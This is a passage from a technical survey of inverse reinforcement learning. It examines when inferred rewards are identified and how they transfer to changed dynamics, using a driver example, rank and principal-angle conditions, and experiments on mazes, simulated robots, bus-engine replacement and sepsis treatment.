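When the potential $h$ is the value function $V$, the altered reward is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ under the logit rule. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to show that the logarithm of the observed policy is a valid inferred reward, whatever the true reward is.

In the driver's case, this reward is −0.13 for turning onto the highway and −2.13 for turning onto the back road. After the turn, the driver can only keep driving. That action has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so extra minutes don't change the total reward. An analyst who re-solves the problem with a 16-minute highway gets the same log-odds of 2 and the same 88% probability of taking the highway. This matches the clone's forecast, even though the analyst inferred a reward and correctly solved the problem under the new dynamics.

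Statistical fit cannot distinguish the log-policy reward from the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the log-policy reward maximizes the likelihood of the recorded actions among all rewards that satisfy the soft Bellman equation, and the true reward achieves the same likelihood.

Some IRL algorithms learn this reward in practice. In adversarial IRL, a classifier is trained to tell the expert's actions from those of a learned policy, while the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. Fu and colleagues show that if the classifier can use any function of the state and action, it learns $\log \pi$. They call this reward heavily "entangled" because it scores each action by how likely the expert is to take it under the training dynamics. An IRL method can improve on cloning after a change of dynamics only if something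 makes it choose a better reward from the equivalent set.

### Questions on which equivalent rewards agree

The toll column in the table is the same for every reward. A toll adds a known amount to the reward of an action and doesn't change the dynamics, so the potentials still cancel. They also cancel if an action is removed, because the remaining actions lead to the same states as before. The analyst can use the log-policy reward in both cases.

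Van der Laan and colleagues prove that comparisons between fixed policies are also safe under the original dynamics and discount factor. Switching to an equivalent reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. For example, always taking the highway beats always taking the back road by 2 under both the true reward (−5 against −7) and the log-policy reward (−0.13 against −2.13).

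Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues developed this point for DDC models in 2021. A counterfactual, meaning a prediction about a changed situation, can have a definite answer even when the reward does not, provided that all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer. They do for a toll of known size. They may not for a subsidy that cuts the cost of one action by a tenth, because a tenth of that cost is a different amount under each reward. They may also give different answers for a new bridge, which adds an action whose reward the old choices did not reveal. They generally give different answers when the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

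So the reward is needed less for some of the changes economists study most, such as a tax of known size, than for the changes of dynamics that motivate transfer in machine learning.

### Time or taste

The analyst can avoid potentials at the fork by assigning each road's total reward directly to the turn onto it, but can then infer from the old choices only that the two totals differ by 2. To forecast the effect of the roadworks, the analyst also needs to know why the driver prefers the highway.

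Suppose each minute of driving lowers the driver's reward by $m$ and taking the highway raises it by $t$. The highway is four minutes shorter, so the old trips imply $4m + t = 2$. Two solutions are $m = 0.5$ with $t = 0$, where the driver cares only about time, and $m = 0$ with $t = 2$, where the driver cares only about being on the highway. Once the highway becomes two minutes longer than the back road, the log-odds of taking it are $t - 2m$. The first solution then predicts that the driver takes the highway on 27% of trips, and the second predicts 88%.

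Observing the driver in both regimes determines $m$ and $t$. If the driver takes the highway on 27% of trips during the roadworks, then $t - 2m = -1$. Combined with the first equation, this gives $m = 0.5$ and $t = 0$. If the share instead stays at 88%, then $t - 2m = 2$, which gives $m = 0$ and $t = 2$.

This solution still assumes that a minute lowers the reward equally on either road. If a minute on the back road lowers it by a separate amount $b$, the two regimes still imply that a highway minute lowers it by 0.5, but they determine the taste for highways $t$ and $b$ only up to $t + 14b = 7$. Both $b = 0.5$ with no taste for highways and $b = 0$ with a taste of 7 fit. These two rewards give the same predictions for any further delay on the highway, but after the landslide on the back road, the first predicts that drivers choose the highway 98% of the time and the second predicts 88%.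 The second regime provided information only about the highway, the part of the environment that changed.

### Fixing part of the reward by assumption

Econometricians usually choose among equivalent rewards with an *anchor restriction*, which fixes the reward of one action in every state. Let $a_0$ be the anchor action and $g(s)$ its assumed reward. Under the logit rule, $\log \pi(a_0 \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a_0) - V(s)$, so

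$$V(s) = g(s) - \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_0)\, V(s').$$

The analyst knows everything in this equation except $V$. The equation is linear and has exactly one solution when $\beta$ is below 1. Substituting that solution into Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward of every other action. Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper is the standard econometric treatment of what such restrictions achieve. The calculation also requires the analyst to know the discount factor and the distribution of the taste shocks.

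The analyst cannot tell from the old choices whether the anchor is right, because every anchor leads to a reward that fits them. A common convention sets the anchor's reward to zero. After the fork, the driver's only available action is "keep driving", so it has to be the anchor, and the convention assumes that the driver doesn't mind extra minutes. The analyst then infers a reward of 2 for turning onto the highway and predicts an 88% chance that the driver takes it during the roadworks. Setting the anchor to −0.5 per minute gives the right forecast, but only because the analyst has assumed the reward per minute, which the forecast depends on.

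For Zurcher's decisions, we could use a more credible anchor by assuming that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage. We would not need to know the amount, because adding the same constant to every reward in a process that never ends changes no choice, whatever the dynamics. But if a worn engine has a lower trade-in value, the assumption is wrong, and the estimated running costs will include part of the lost trade-in value.

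Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the method to restrictions that fix an average of the rewards in each state, so the analyst can set that average from outside data instead of by convention. In medicine, records of patients' outcomes under standard care could supply the average reward of the treatments that doctors usually choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the general version practical in two steps, estimating the policy and then solving a linear Bellman equation. In its experiments, adding a separate sample of outcomes improved reward recovery in a problem with 20 actions.

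Machine-learning researchers more often restrict what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues assume that it depends only on the state, $r(s)$. Adding a potential usually makes the reward depend on the action too, because different actions lead to states with different potentials. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior in one environment works under all dynamics, provided the true reward is also state-only and the original dynamics satisfy a *decomposability condition*. Roughly, this condition requires the transitions to connect the states closely enough that any potential that varies between states makes the reward depend on the action. If the dynamics are also deterministic, the ideal solution of their version of adversarial IRL is the true reward up to a constant.

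The driver's roads do not satisfy the condition. Each highway position leads only to the next, so the analyst can move the highway's whole penalty to its last minute without making any reward depend on an action. Roadworks near the start of the highway would then appear to carry no penalty. If the driver could also pull over and wait at any position, the analyst could infer from how rarely they did so how much better it was to be further along, which would rule out the false reward. Fu and colleagues note that adding a way to stay in place is enough to meet the condition when the states are otherwise well connected.

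The restriction to state-only rewards also excludes many ordinary preferences. Rust's model, for example, includes a cost of replacing an engine, which depends on the action and so can't be represented by a function of mileage alone.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond to criticism that decomposability is too idealized. They replace it with a condition on the matrix $P$ of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. They claim that, as the discount factor approaches 1, a state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if $P - I$ has rank $|\mathcal{S}|-1$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. They show that a large transition matrix with rows drawn uniformly at random almost certainly meets this condition, and therefore conclude that the training algorithms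 cause adversarial IRL's poor transfer in some experiments.

The condition seems too weak as they state it. Suppose the driver returns to the fork after every trip. All the states then belong to a single loop, so $P - I$ has the required rank. But the analyst can still move a cost from one highway position to the next without changing any choice, and the inferred reward will be wrong if roadworks slow traffic at only one of the two positions. The random-matrix argument also fits roads poorly, since a random row lets a state lead directly to every other state, while a position on a road leads to one or two. Zhang and colleagues report similar results when they know some features of the environment, such as the location of obstacles.

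### Demonstrations from two environments

A second environment can replace these assumptions with evidence, as the roadworks did for the taste for highways. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two sufficiently different transition laws determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both and the analyst knows the policies exactly. Demonstrations under the same law but with two different discount factors are also enough. They motivate the problem with Lucas's critique.

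Demonstrations in a single environment cannot reveal a change in the reward of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$, where $h$ is a potential. The same is true in a second environment, except that the expectation uses the new transition law. A false reward can therefore fit both sets of demonstrations only if its error has this form in both environments, possibly with different potentials. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates Cao and colleagues' requirement as the condition that no non-trivial pair of potentials produces the same altered reward in both environments.

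Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express "sufficiently different" as a rank condition that a computer can check. Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the two transition laws as matrices, with a row for each state and action and a column for each next state. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies a function of the state to every action in that state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when

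$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E - \beta P_0,\;\; E - \beta P_1\,\big] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

Each half of the matrix spans the reward changes that leave behavior in one environment unchanged, a space of $|\mathcal{S}|$ dimensions. Both spaces always contain the constants, so the rank is at most $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. Any further overlap lowers the rank and leaves the reward ambiguous by more than a constant.

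The driver's two regimes fail this test. Roadworks do not affect the back road, so a potential that varies only along the back road changes the reward in the same undetectable way in both regimes. The analyst therefore could not separate the driver's dislike of time on the back road from the taste for highways.

Rolland and colleagues extend their results to rewards that are linear in known features, to approximate transition matrices and to any number of experts. They also prove that identification fails when there are exogenous variables, which evolve independently of the agent's actions. For example, if rain follows the same pattern in both environments, we cannot learn from the driver's choices how much the driver dislikes rain itself. This gap does not affect predictions of the driver's choices, because the driver cannot change the weather in the new environment either.

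The theorems on two environments assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also let it depend on the next state, as $r(s,a,s')$. Data from one environment then cannot guarantee transfer without more assumptions. Suppose an action leads to next states with probabilities $p$ in the old environment and different probabilities $p'$ in the new one. There is always a function $d(s')$ whose average is 0 under $p$ and 1 under $p'$. Adding a multiple of $d$ to this action's reward does not affect choices in the old environment, but it can change the action's average reward in the new one by any amount.

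One such ambiguity is the penalty for a minute in a queue, which we cannot infer from a log without queues. Data from several old environments helps only if the new transition probabilities are a weighted sum of the old ones.

### When the environments are nearly alike

A rank condition either holds or fails, and when it holds, exact knowledge of the policies determines the reward. In practice, analysts estimate the policies from a finite log. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which the rank condition is almost no use when policies are estimated this way.

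Their example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The expert gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 makes it slightly higher. Because the actions barely affect where the expert goes, the expert chooses almost at random in both environments. The rank condition holds however small the increase in probability is. Yet the true reward with its sign reversed explains the behavior exactly in the first environment and almost exactly in the second.

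In a third environment, the agent can decide whether to stay in state 1. An agent that optimizes the reversed reward chooses to leave and loses about 4.81 in value, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with *principal angles*, which generalize the angle between two lines to spaces of more dimensions. Here they measure how closely the undetectable reward changes of one environment line up with those of the other. The first angle is always zero because both environments fail to detect constants. If the second angle, $\theta_2$, is also zero, they share another blind spot and the rank condition fails. If $\theta_2$ is small but positive, the condition holds but the data barely distinguish some very different rewards. Suppose both experts come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value under the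 inferred reward. The regret from using that reward under any other transition law is then at most

$$\frac{C\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The constant $C$ can also be very large because, with the usual entropy bonus, one of its factors grows exponentially with the effective horizon $1/(1-\beta)$. For rewards of up to 1, an entropy weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound covers the worst case and may be loose. It guarantees very little in practice, but it shows what makes a pair of environments informative.

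They tested the idea on a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent off course. Two experts faced equally strong winds, each from a different fixed direction. Stronger wind increased the second principal angle, and the inferred rewards then transferred better to a third wind direction and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

They also prove that a reward inferred from one expert in a single environment transfers with a small error if the new dynamics are close enough to the old ones, even though it cannot transfer exactly. In the driver example, the true reward predicts 82% after a one-minute delay on the highway and the log-policy reward predicts 88%, a gap of 6 percentage points. After a six-minute delay, the gap is 61 points.

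Econometricians call this difficulty weak identification. Suppose the second regime in the driver's log delays the highway by only six seconds, and the analyst has 10,000 trips from each regime. Two equations still determine the penalty per minute and the taste for highways, but the standard error on a penalty of 0.5 per minute is about 0.43, compared with 0.006 for the six-minute delay.

*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) studies the problem for firms whose profits depend on what their rivals do. In this setting, the analyst needs variation in the rivals' behavior as well as in the dynamics, and neither can substitute for the other when payoffs are unrestricted. Rivals' entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can satisfy a rank condition while supplying almost no information. If a firm's payoff depends on each rival separately, reducing the variation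 tenfold means the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data. If it depends on what two rivals do jointly, the analyst needs about ten thousand times as much.

An example from the US airline industry covers 241 routes on which both American and Southwest appear. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so there is little evidence of how American would behave without it. Some effects of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs were identified according to the rank calculation, but even the most precisely estimated of them had an interval 52.7 logit units wide, compared with a range of 8.9 in the observed behavior.

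### Choosing where to watch

When a researcher can alter the environment, it makes sense to choose changes that reveal the parts of the reward not yet identified. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the next environment from a finite set.

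The method measures the information in an environment by how strongly the expert's behavior there would respond to a small change in the reward. If behavior would not respond, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal the change. This is the case for adding a potential or changing the reward of a state the agent can't reach. The learner first collects demonstrations from each environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to predict these responses. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most to what earlier demonstrations have revealed.

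Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the regret in the worst environment of the set. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm},$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds and $m$ the number of demonstrations in each round. The dimension $d_U$ counts the independent parts of the reward that the set of environments can reveal. The quantity $d_\star$ also takes account of random variation in the demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the first phase but not this rate. Their corresponding bound for visiting every environment in turn has the number of environments in place of $d_U$, so active choice has the better guarantee when many environments are redundant.

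For an environment outside the set, the bound has an additional term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This term measures how much the new environment depends on parts of the reward that cannot be inferred from any of the available environments. The reward for the driver's minutes on back roads is one such part if the only available changes are roadworks on the highway.

In experiments on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, each method received 100 demonstrations from simulated experts. The table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 environments not used in training. The two columns differ in whether the ten training environments were all about equally different from each other or some were much more alike than others.

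| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL with each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

IRL did worse than behavioral cloning when both had demonstrations from only one environment, but better once it had demonstrations from several. A method that learned a single robust policy by imitation in varied environments scored 4.91 in the first column, much closer to the best results, but 24.47 in the second. Villin and colleagues found that every method performed about equally well on the training environments when those environments all revealed the same information about the reward.

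Active choice helped more in a set of 100 mazes with the same goals and different walls. Without the first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert wanders evenly through an open maze with blocked goals, we can infer that the reachable squares are all equally good. We could not infer this from an expert heading straight for a goal.

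The simulated experts followed the logit rule exactly, and the learner was given the noise level of their choices. The rewards were linear in known features, and the environments were small enough for exact computation. Villin and colleagues prove that if the experts deviate from the assumed rule, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the experts' suboptimality. They leave larger environments, where the learner would have to approximate the optimal policy for each candidate, to future work.

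## Tests of inferred rewards in changed environments

When Villin and colleagues inferred rewards from a single environment, the rewards transferred worse than a cloned policy. Most other experiments on transfer also use demonstrations from one environment, so they must rely on restrictions on the reward. They differ in what they change for the test. The maze, walking-robot, bus-engine and sepsis experiments change the dynamics. A gridworld study keeps the dynamics and checks the policy in states that the demonstrations rarely reach, and a study of Google Maps routes changes little except the trips. Of two tests on human choices, one adds a school subsidy to the payoffs and the other uses new groups of people and new lotteries.

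### The altered maze and the disabled ant

In the best-known early tests, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated expert on the true reward, then used adversarial IRL to infer a reward from the expert's behavior. The IRL algorithm was given only that behavior, not the true reward. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward in a different simulated environment. They compared it with a copied policy, which they moved to the new environment without retraining, and with a policy trained there on the true reward.

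The copied policy came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like adversarial IRL, GAIL trains a policy against a classifier, but it does not infer a reward. Unlike behavioral cloning, it runs the policy in the training environment during training.

Fu and colleagues first tested adversarial IRL on a randomly generated problem with 16 states and 4 actions, in which only one state gives a reward. When they let the inferred reward depend only on the state, the algorithm recovered the true reward, and re-optimizing it under new dynamics gave the best policy. When they let the inferred reward depend on the action too, the re-optimized policy was only slightly better than choosing actions at random. We would expect this if the algorithm had learned something close to the log-policy reward.

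Fu and colleagues then tried a small maze in which a point has to reach a goal. A wall forces the point to go around on the left during training and on the right afterwards. The copied policy heads for the old gap, which is now blocked, and scores −29.9 (closer to zero is better). For comparison, Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on the true reward in the two versions of the maze, and they averaged −7.37 and −7.33. Of the inferred rewards that Fu and colleagues tested, only the state-only reward from adversarial IRL consistently led the point to the goal.

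Another test changed the learner's body instead of its surroundings. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it had to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, one trained on the state-only inferred reward scored 130.3, and the copied policy scored −58.8. An older adversarial IRL method scored about −44, but we cannot attribute that score to the altered legs because the method had also failed on most tasks without any change.

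The ant moved when trained on the inferred reward, but its score averaged 130.3, only 41% of the 315.5 it averaged when trained on the true reward. Both averages are over five runs, with no measure of spread. The true-reward score also depends on the training algorithm. Arnob trained the disabled ant on the true reward with a newer algorithm, and it averaged 1,089. Some of the gap between 130.3 and 315.5 could therefore come from the training and not from errors in the inferred reward.

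Restricting the reward to states lowered scores when the dynamics did not change. On the ordinary ant, the expert scored 1,537.9, GAIL 1,358.7 and state-only adversarial IRL 1,089.3. On the half-cheetah, another simulated running robot, GAIL scored 1,642.8 and the state-only method 891.9. In both cases, an engineer who did not expect the dynamics to change would have done better with GAIL's copied policy.

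### Later attempts on the same tests

Other researchers reused these environments and got mixed results. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports scores close to the expert's in all five trials, on both the altered maze and an ant with disabled front legs.

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. On the disabled ant, this reward gave a score of 141.1, and an older maximum-entropy method gave 145.5. The paper's scores for adversarial IRL and the true reward match Fu and colleagues' to the decimal, so they probably come from that earlier paper rather than new runs. Its score for the copied policy, −29.9, appears to be Fu and colleagues' maze score, since their ant score was −58.8. The slip doesn't affect the ranking, but it means the study offers no independent check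 on the copied policy.

Ni and colleagues also had trouble reproducing adversarial IRL on ordinary imitation tasks. Even after much tuning, their version reached at most 19% of the expert's return on four simulated robots.

Arnob's version of adversarial IRL solved the altered maze, though its results varied widely between runs, and it failed to transfer to the disabled ant. He suspected that the way Fu and colleagues changed the ant's legs had made relearning easier, and he called for tests with more varied bodies.

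*oIRL* (2020) compares two changes of body for an ant that learns to crawl sideways. Adversarial IRL scored an average of 134.3 when one leg was shorter and −11.6 when all the legs were twice as long. Both tests started from the same task and method, so success after one change of body is weak evidence of success after another.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the conditions for transfer usually hold, and they attribute the failures to the training algorithms. They distinguish *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own experience, from *off-policy* algorithms, which can reuse experience that other policies gathered. Their experiment uses an on-policy algorithm (PPO) or an off-policy one (SAC) to learn the reward, and then either one to train the new policy on it, giving four combinations in all.

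Zhang and colleagues ran all four combinations on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, with five random seeds each. Learning the reward with PPO and the new policy with SAC worked best overall and came close to training on the true reward. The combinations that learned the reward with SAC did poorly. This is consistent with Arnob's failure, since he also learned the reward with SAC. A behaviorally cloned baseline did worse than the best combination in all five tests. They present these results only as learning curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

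Their explanation is less convincing than the pattern. They argue that off-policy algorithms add noise to training by weighting old experience by how likely the current policy would be to repeat it. But the SAC update that Arnob describes has no such weights. *OPIRL* (2021) is also a counterexample, since it learns its reward off-policy and reports near-optimal performance in an altered maze where other IRL methods fell short.

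Copied policies did badly in all these studies, but the tests made that likely. The researchers blocked the old route in each maze and disabled the legs that the ant's old gait needed. A change that left the old behavior mostly workable would be a harder test for IRL, because the copied policy would lose less performance and errors in the inferred reward would matter more to the comparison.

### Simulated bus engines

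econirl is a software package with estimators from both econometrics and machine learning. The package's documentation includes a simulation based on Rust's bus problem. It is one author's software documentation, without peer review, and the author simulated the data from the same model that the structural estimators assume. The results therefore show how well those estimators do when their assumptions are correct.

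econirl's *Bus engine replacement* divides mileage into 20 bands. Keeping an engine costs 0.01 per band in each period, replacing it costs 2, and the discount factor is 0.95. Each estimator receives the same records of 500 simulated buses over 80 periods, and the author repeats the exercise three times.

econirl's *Simulation Studies* defines the two measures that matter here. *Policy distance* is the gap between the estimated and true choice probabilities. With only two actions, a distance of 0.01 means that the probability of replacing an engine is off by one percentage point on average. The other measure is the regret from choosing according to the recovered model. Estimators that recover a reward re-solve the decision problem after each of three changes: a shift in a payoff, new transition probabilities, and a penalty on an action. The penalty is really another change in payoffs, because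 both actions remain available.

The newest version, from July 2026, lists five estimators. The June 2026 version listed thirteen, including a deep IRL method that represents the reward with a neural network. The July version omits that method but gives the same figures for the estimators that remain. The last two rows of the table come only from the June version.

| Method | Policy distance | Regret, no change | New payoff | New dynamics | Penalized action |
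|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's full-solution method | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| Two-step method | 0.0078 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 |
| GLADIUS | 0.0095 | 0.0773 | 0.0795 | 0.0631 | 0.0542 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.0528 | 0.0251 | 0.0261 | 0.0140 | 0.0025 |
| Deep maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.0092 | 3.3450 | 3.2419 | 1.6305 | 0.0005 |

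The structural estimators and maximum causal entropy IRL, which all use the same two cost features, lost almost nothing after any change. Maximum causal entropy IRL matches Rust's method in every column, as expected, because the two are mathematically equivalent. So whether the reward has the right form matters more here than whether a method is called "structural" or "IRL". GLADIUS, the method of Kang and colleagues, uses neural networks and lost more, though still less than 0.1.

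The deep IRL method's choice probabilities are nearly as accurate as those of Rust's method, yet its regret is more than 4,000 times as large. Shaping-equivalent rewards do not explain this, because they cause no loss in the original environment, where the deep method's regret is already 3.35. A policy with nearly correct choice probabilities could hardly lose that much. The accuracy of the choice probabilities must therefore have been measured on the policy the method fitted, and the regret on a policy computed afterwards from the reward it reported.

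The reported costs support this reading. econirl lists the deep method's estimates as −0.082 per mileage band and 0.568 per replacement, compared with true values of 0.01 and 2. The negative sign makes mileage a benefit. If we re-solve the problem with these estimates, the chance of replacing an engine is 36% per period when it is new and falls almost to zero as it wears out. Under the true costs, the chance starts at 12% and rises to about 23%.

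If mileage grows as it does in econirl's *Fleet maintenance (multi-component bus engine replacement)*, we estimate that the policy computed from the wrong costs loses roughly 3.5 for a bus with a new engine, close to the reported 3.35. Perhaps the neural network's own reward fits the choices and the two costs summarize it poorly, but this is a guess, because the documentation doesn't give a reason. An analyst who had checked only the policy distance would have missed the problem. Adversarial IRL was almost six times further from the true choice probabilities, but its regret under the new dynamics was only 0.014.

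The changes were not very demanding, since every method lost less under the new dynamics than before. The penalty made the choice so easy that even the deep method lost only 0.0005, probably because the penalty outweighed the rest of the reward. The table also has no row for behavioral cloning, so we cannot tell how much the inferred rewards improved on copying.

The fleet study is a harder test for the structural estimators. Each bus has three components that wear separately, which gives 216 states, and running costs include both a linear and a quadratic term in total mileage. The records cover 200 fleets for 35 periods, repeated only twice. Rust's method had a regret of 0.006 before any change, 0.028 under new dynamics and 0.091 after the action penalty. The two-step method had regrets of 0.019, 0.167 and 0.724 in the same three cases.

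The two-step method's regret may have grown so much because it underestimated running costs at high mileage. Its average linear cost was 1.296 instead of 1, and its average quadratic cost was 0.205 instead of 0.5. These errors cancel at moderate wear, so at a total mileage of 1 on the study's scale, the true and estimated running costs are both 1.50. At the maximum of 2.5, the true cost is 5.6 and the estimate is 4.5. Operators normally replace the components before then, so the records contain less evidence about high mileage. If the penalty applies to replacement, operators keep worn components longer, and the difference between the true and estimated costs begins to affect their choices.

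### States that the demonstrations rarely reach

Another simulation in econirl's documentation, *Gridworld navigation*, does not change the dynamics. A simulated person walks across an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner, moving in one of four directions or staying put at each step. The reward has a small penalty for each step, a penalty for distance from the goal and a large bonus for reaching it. The 500 recorded walks all start from the same corner, so they rarely visit squares far from the usual paths. The test measures how closely each method predicts choices across the grid, including those squares.

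The June 2026 version includes a cloning baseline:

| Method | Policy distance |
|---|---|
| Rust's full-solution method | 0.0004 |
| Two-step method | 0.0081 |
| f-IRL | 0.0509 |
| Behavioral cloning | 0.1298 |
| GLADIUS | 0.2208 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.3632 |
| Deep maximum causal entropy IRL | 0.3986 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.6152 |

Cloning did better than every IRL method except f-IRL, and it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 251 seconds for maximum causal entropy IRL. The structural estimators did much better than cloning because the author had specified the correct form of the reward. They had only three weights to estimate, so choices on the common paths could be used to predict choices on squares that nobody visited. A clone can generalize from one square to another only if its own model links them.

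Maximum causal entropy IRL had matched Rust's method exactly on the bus problem, but here its policy collapsed in one of the three repetitions, even though it had the correct features. This happened because changing the reward in some directions had almost no effect on the fit, and the search drifted in those directions.

The study reports no regret, on the grounds that choices identify only one of the three reward weights. According to the documentation, the step and distance penalties are the same for every action in a square, so they cancel out of the choice probabilities. That would be true of a single decision, but in a sequence of decisions, a penalty for each step spent away from the goal is still a reason to reach it sooner. The argument therefore doesn't establish that the weights are unidentified. The results also concern squares with little data under the old dynamics, not a new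 environment. The latest version, econirl's *Gridworld navigation* of July 2026, no longer includes cloning or f-IRL.

### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Most of these studies first infer a reward, then treat it as known when they compute the new policy. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether it is better to estimate the reward and the policy together. They assume the analyst has expert demonstrations from the old environment and records of transitions, but not rewards, from the new one.

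The reason for estimating them together lies in how errors in the first step reach the second. With an anchor action $a_0$, the analyst can recover the reward from a function $q_1$ that solves a linear equation in the old environment,

$$q_1 = u + \beta_1 P_1 q_1,$$

where $u$ is the log-probability of the expert's action minus the assumed reward of $a_0$, and $P_1 q_1$ is the average of $q_1$ at the next state if the person then takes $a_0$. The reward of any action is its $q_1$ minus the $q_1$ of $a_0$ in the same state, plus the assumed reward of $a_0$. Write this subtraction as $M q_1$.

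In practice, an estimate of $q_1$ doesn't solve the equation exactly, for example because the analyst stopped training a neural network too early. The imbalance that remains is

$$b_1(q_1) = u + \beta_1 P_1 q_1 - q_1.$$

The sequential method does not account for this imbalance after the first step. If $q_1$ is off by $e$, the reward is off by $Me$, and the second step optimizes the wrong reward. To a first approximation, doubling $e$ doubles the error in the new values.

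The joint method solves the equations for the old and new environments as one system. Hao and colleagues show that this amounts to adding a correction to the equation for the new environment:

$$M (I - \beta_1 P_1)^{-1} b_1(q_1).$$

Substituting the definition of $b_1$ turns the correction into $M(q_1^\star - q_1)$, where $q_1^\star$ is the exact solution. Adding this correction to the estimated reward replaces $q_1$ with $q_1^\star$, so a small error in $q_1$ has no first-order effect on the new values.

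Suppose there is one state, the discount factor is 0.9, and the equation is $q = 1 + 0.9q$, which has the solution 10. If the analyst stops at 9, the imbalance between the two sides is $1 + 8.1 - 9 = 0.1$. Dividing it by $1 - 0.9$ gives 1, which is exactly the error in the estimate. The imbalance can therefore be used to correct the error, but the sequential method discards it.

The cancellation is exact only if the analyst knows the old transition probabilities. Errors in estimating either these probabilities or the new dynamics affect both methods. The joint method also estimates more at once, so Hao and colleagues do not claim it is better in every finite sample. With unlimited data, the two methods would give the same answer.

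They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. They used the simulator's original dynamics for the demonstrations. For the new environment, they changed how patients' conditions develop, the discount factor and the policy's randomness. The anchor action was to give no treatment. Each result is an average over 10 draws of the data, with 10 training runs on each draw. The table shows the case with the fewest demonstrations (2,500 episodes, compared with 25,000 from the new environment) and the least random new policy. All figures except regret are mean squared errors.

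| Measure | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Error in the new action values | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Error in the new state values | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Error in the reward | 5.63 | 4.76 |

Joint estimation reduced the error in the state values by 92% but regret by less than 2%. At the two other levels of randomness, it reduced regret by about 4% and 1%. Most of the sequential method's error was in its estimates of how valuable the chosen treatments were, and this error had little effect on which treatments the policy chose. The joint method would therefore greatly improve an analyst's forecast of the benefit of a new treatment policy but would do very little to improve the policy itself.

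A variant that starts from the sequential solution and learns a joint correction also had a regret of 0.168, although its reward error was 18.6, more than three times the sequential method's. Much of that error came from poor estimates of the value of giving no treatment, which enters the reward of every other action in the same state. An error shared by all the treatments in a state does not change how they rank against each other. The overall accuracy of an inferred reward therefore does not reliably predict how well a policy based on it will do.

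The experiment is one of the few that change the dynamics and report regret directly. It shows that one way of transferring a reward is slightly better than another, but without a cloning baseline it can't show whether either is better than copying the expert. The simulated expert also follows the assumed choice rule exactly, and the altered dynamics lead only to states that were already possible.

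### Tests on human choices

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024), which Rawat and Rust mention, tests IRL on real trips. Barnes and colleagues use the inferred road preferences to recommend routes. They report a 16–24% improvement in route quality, measured by how well the recommended routes match those people took.

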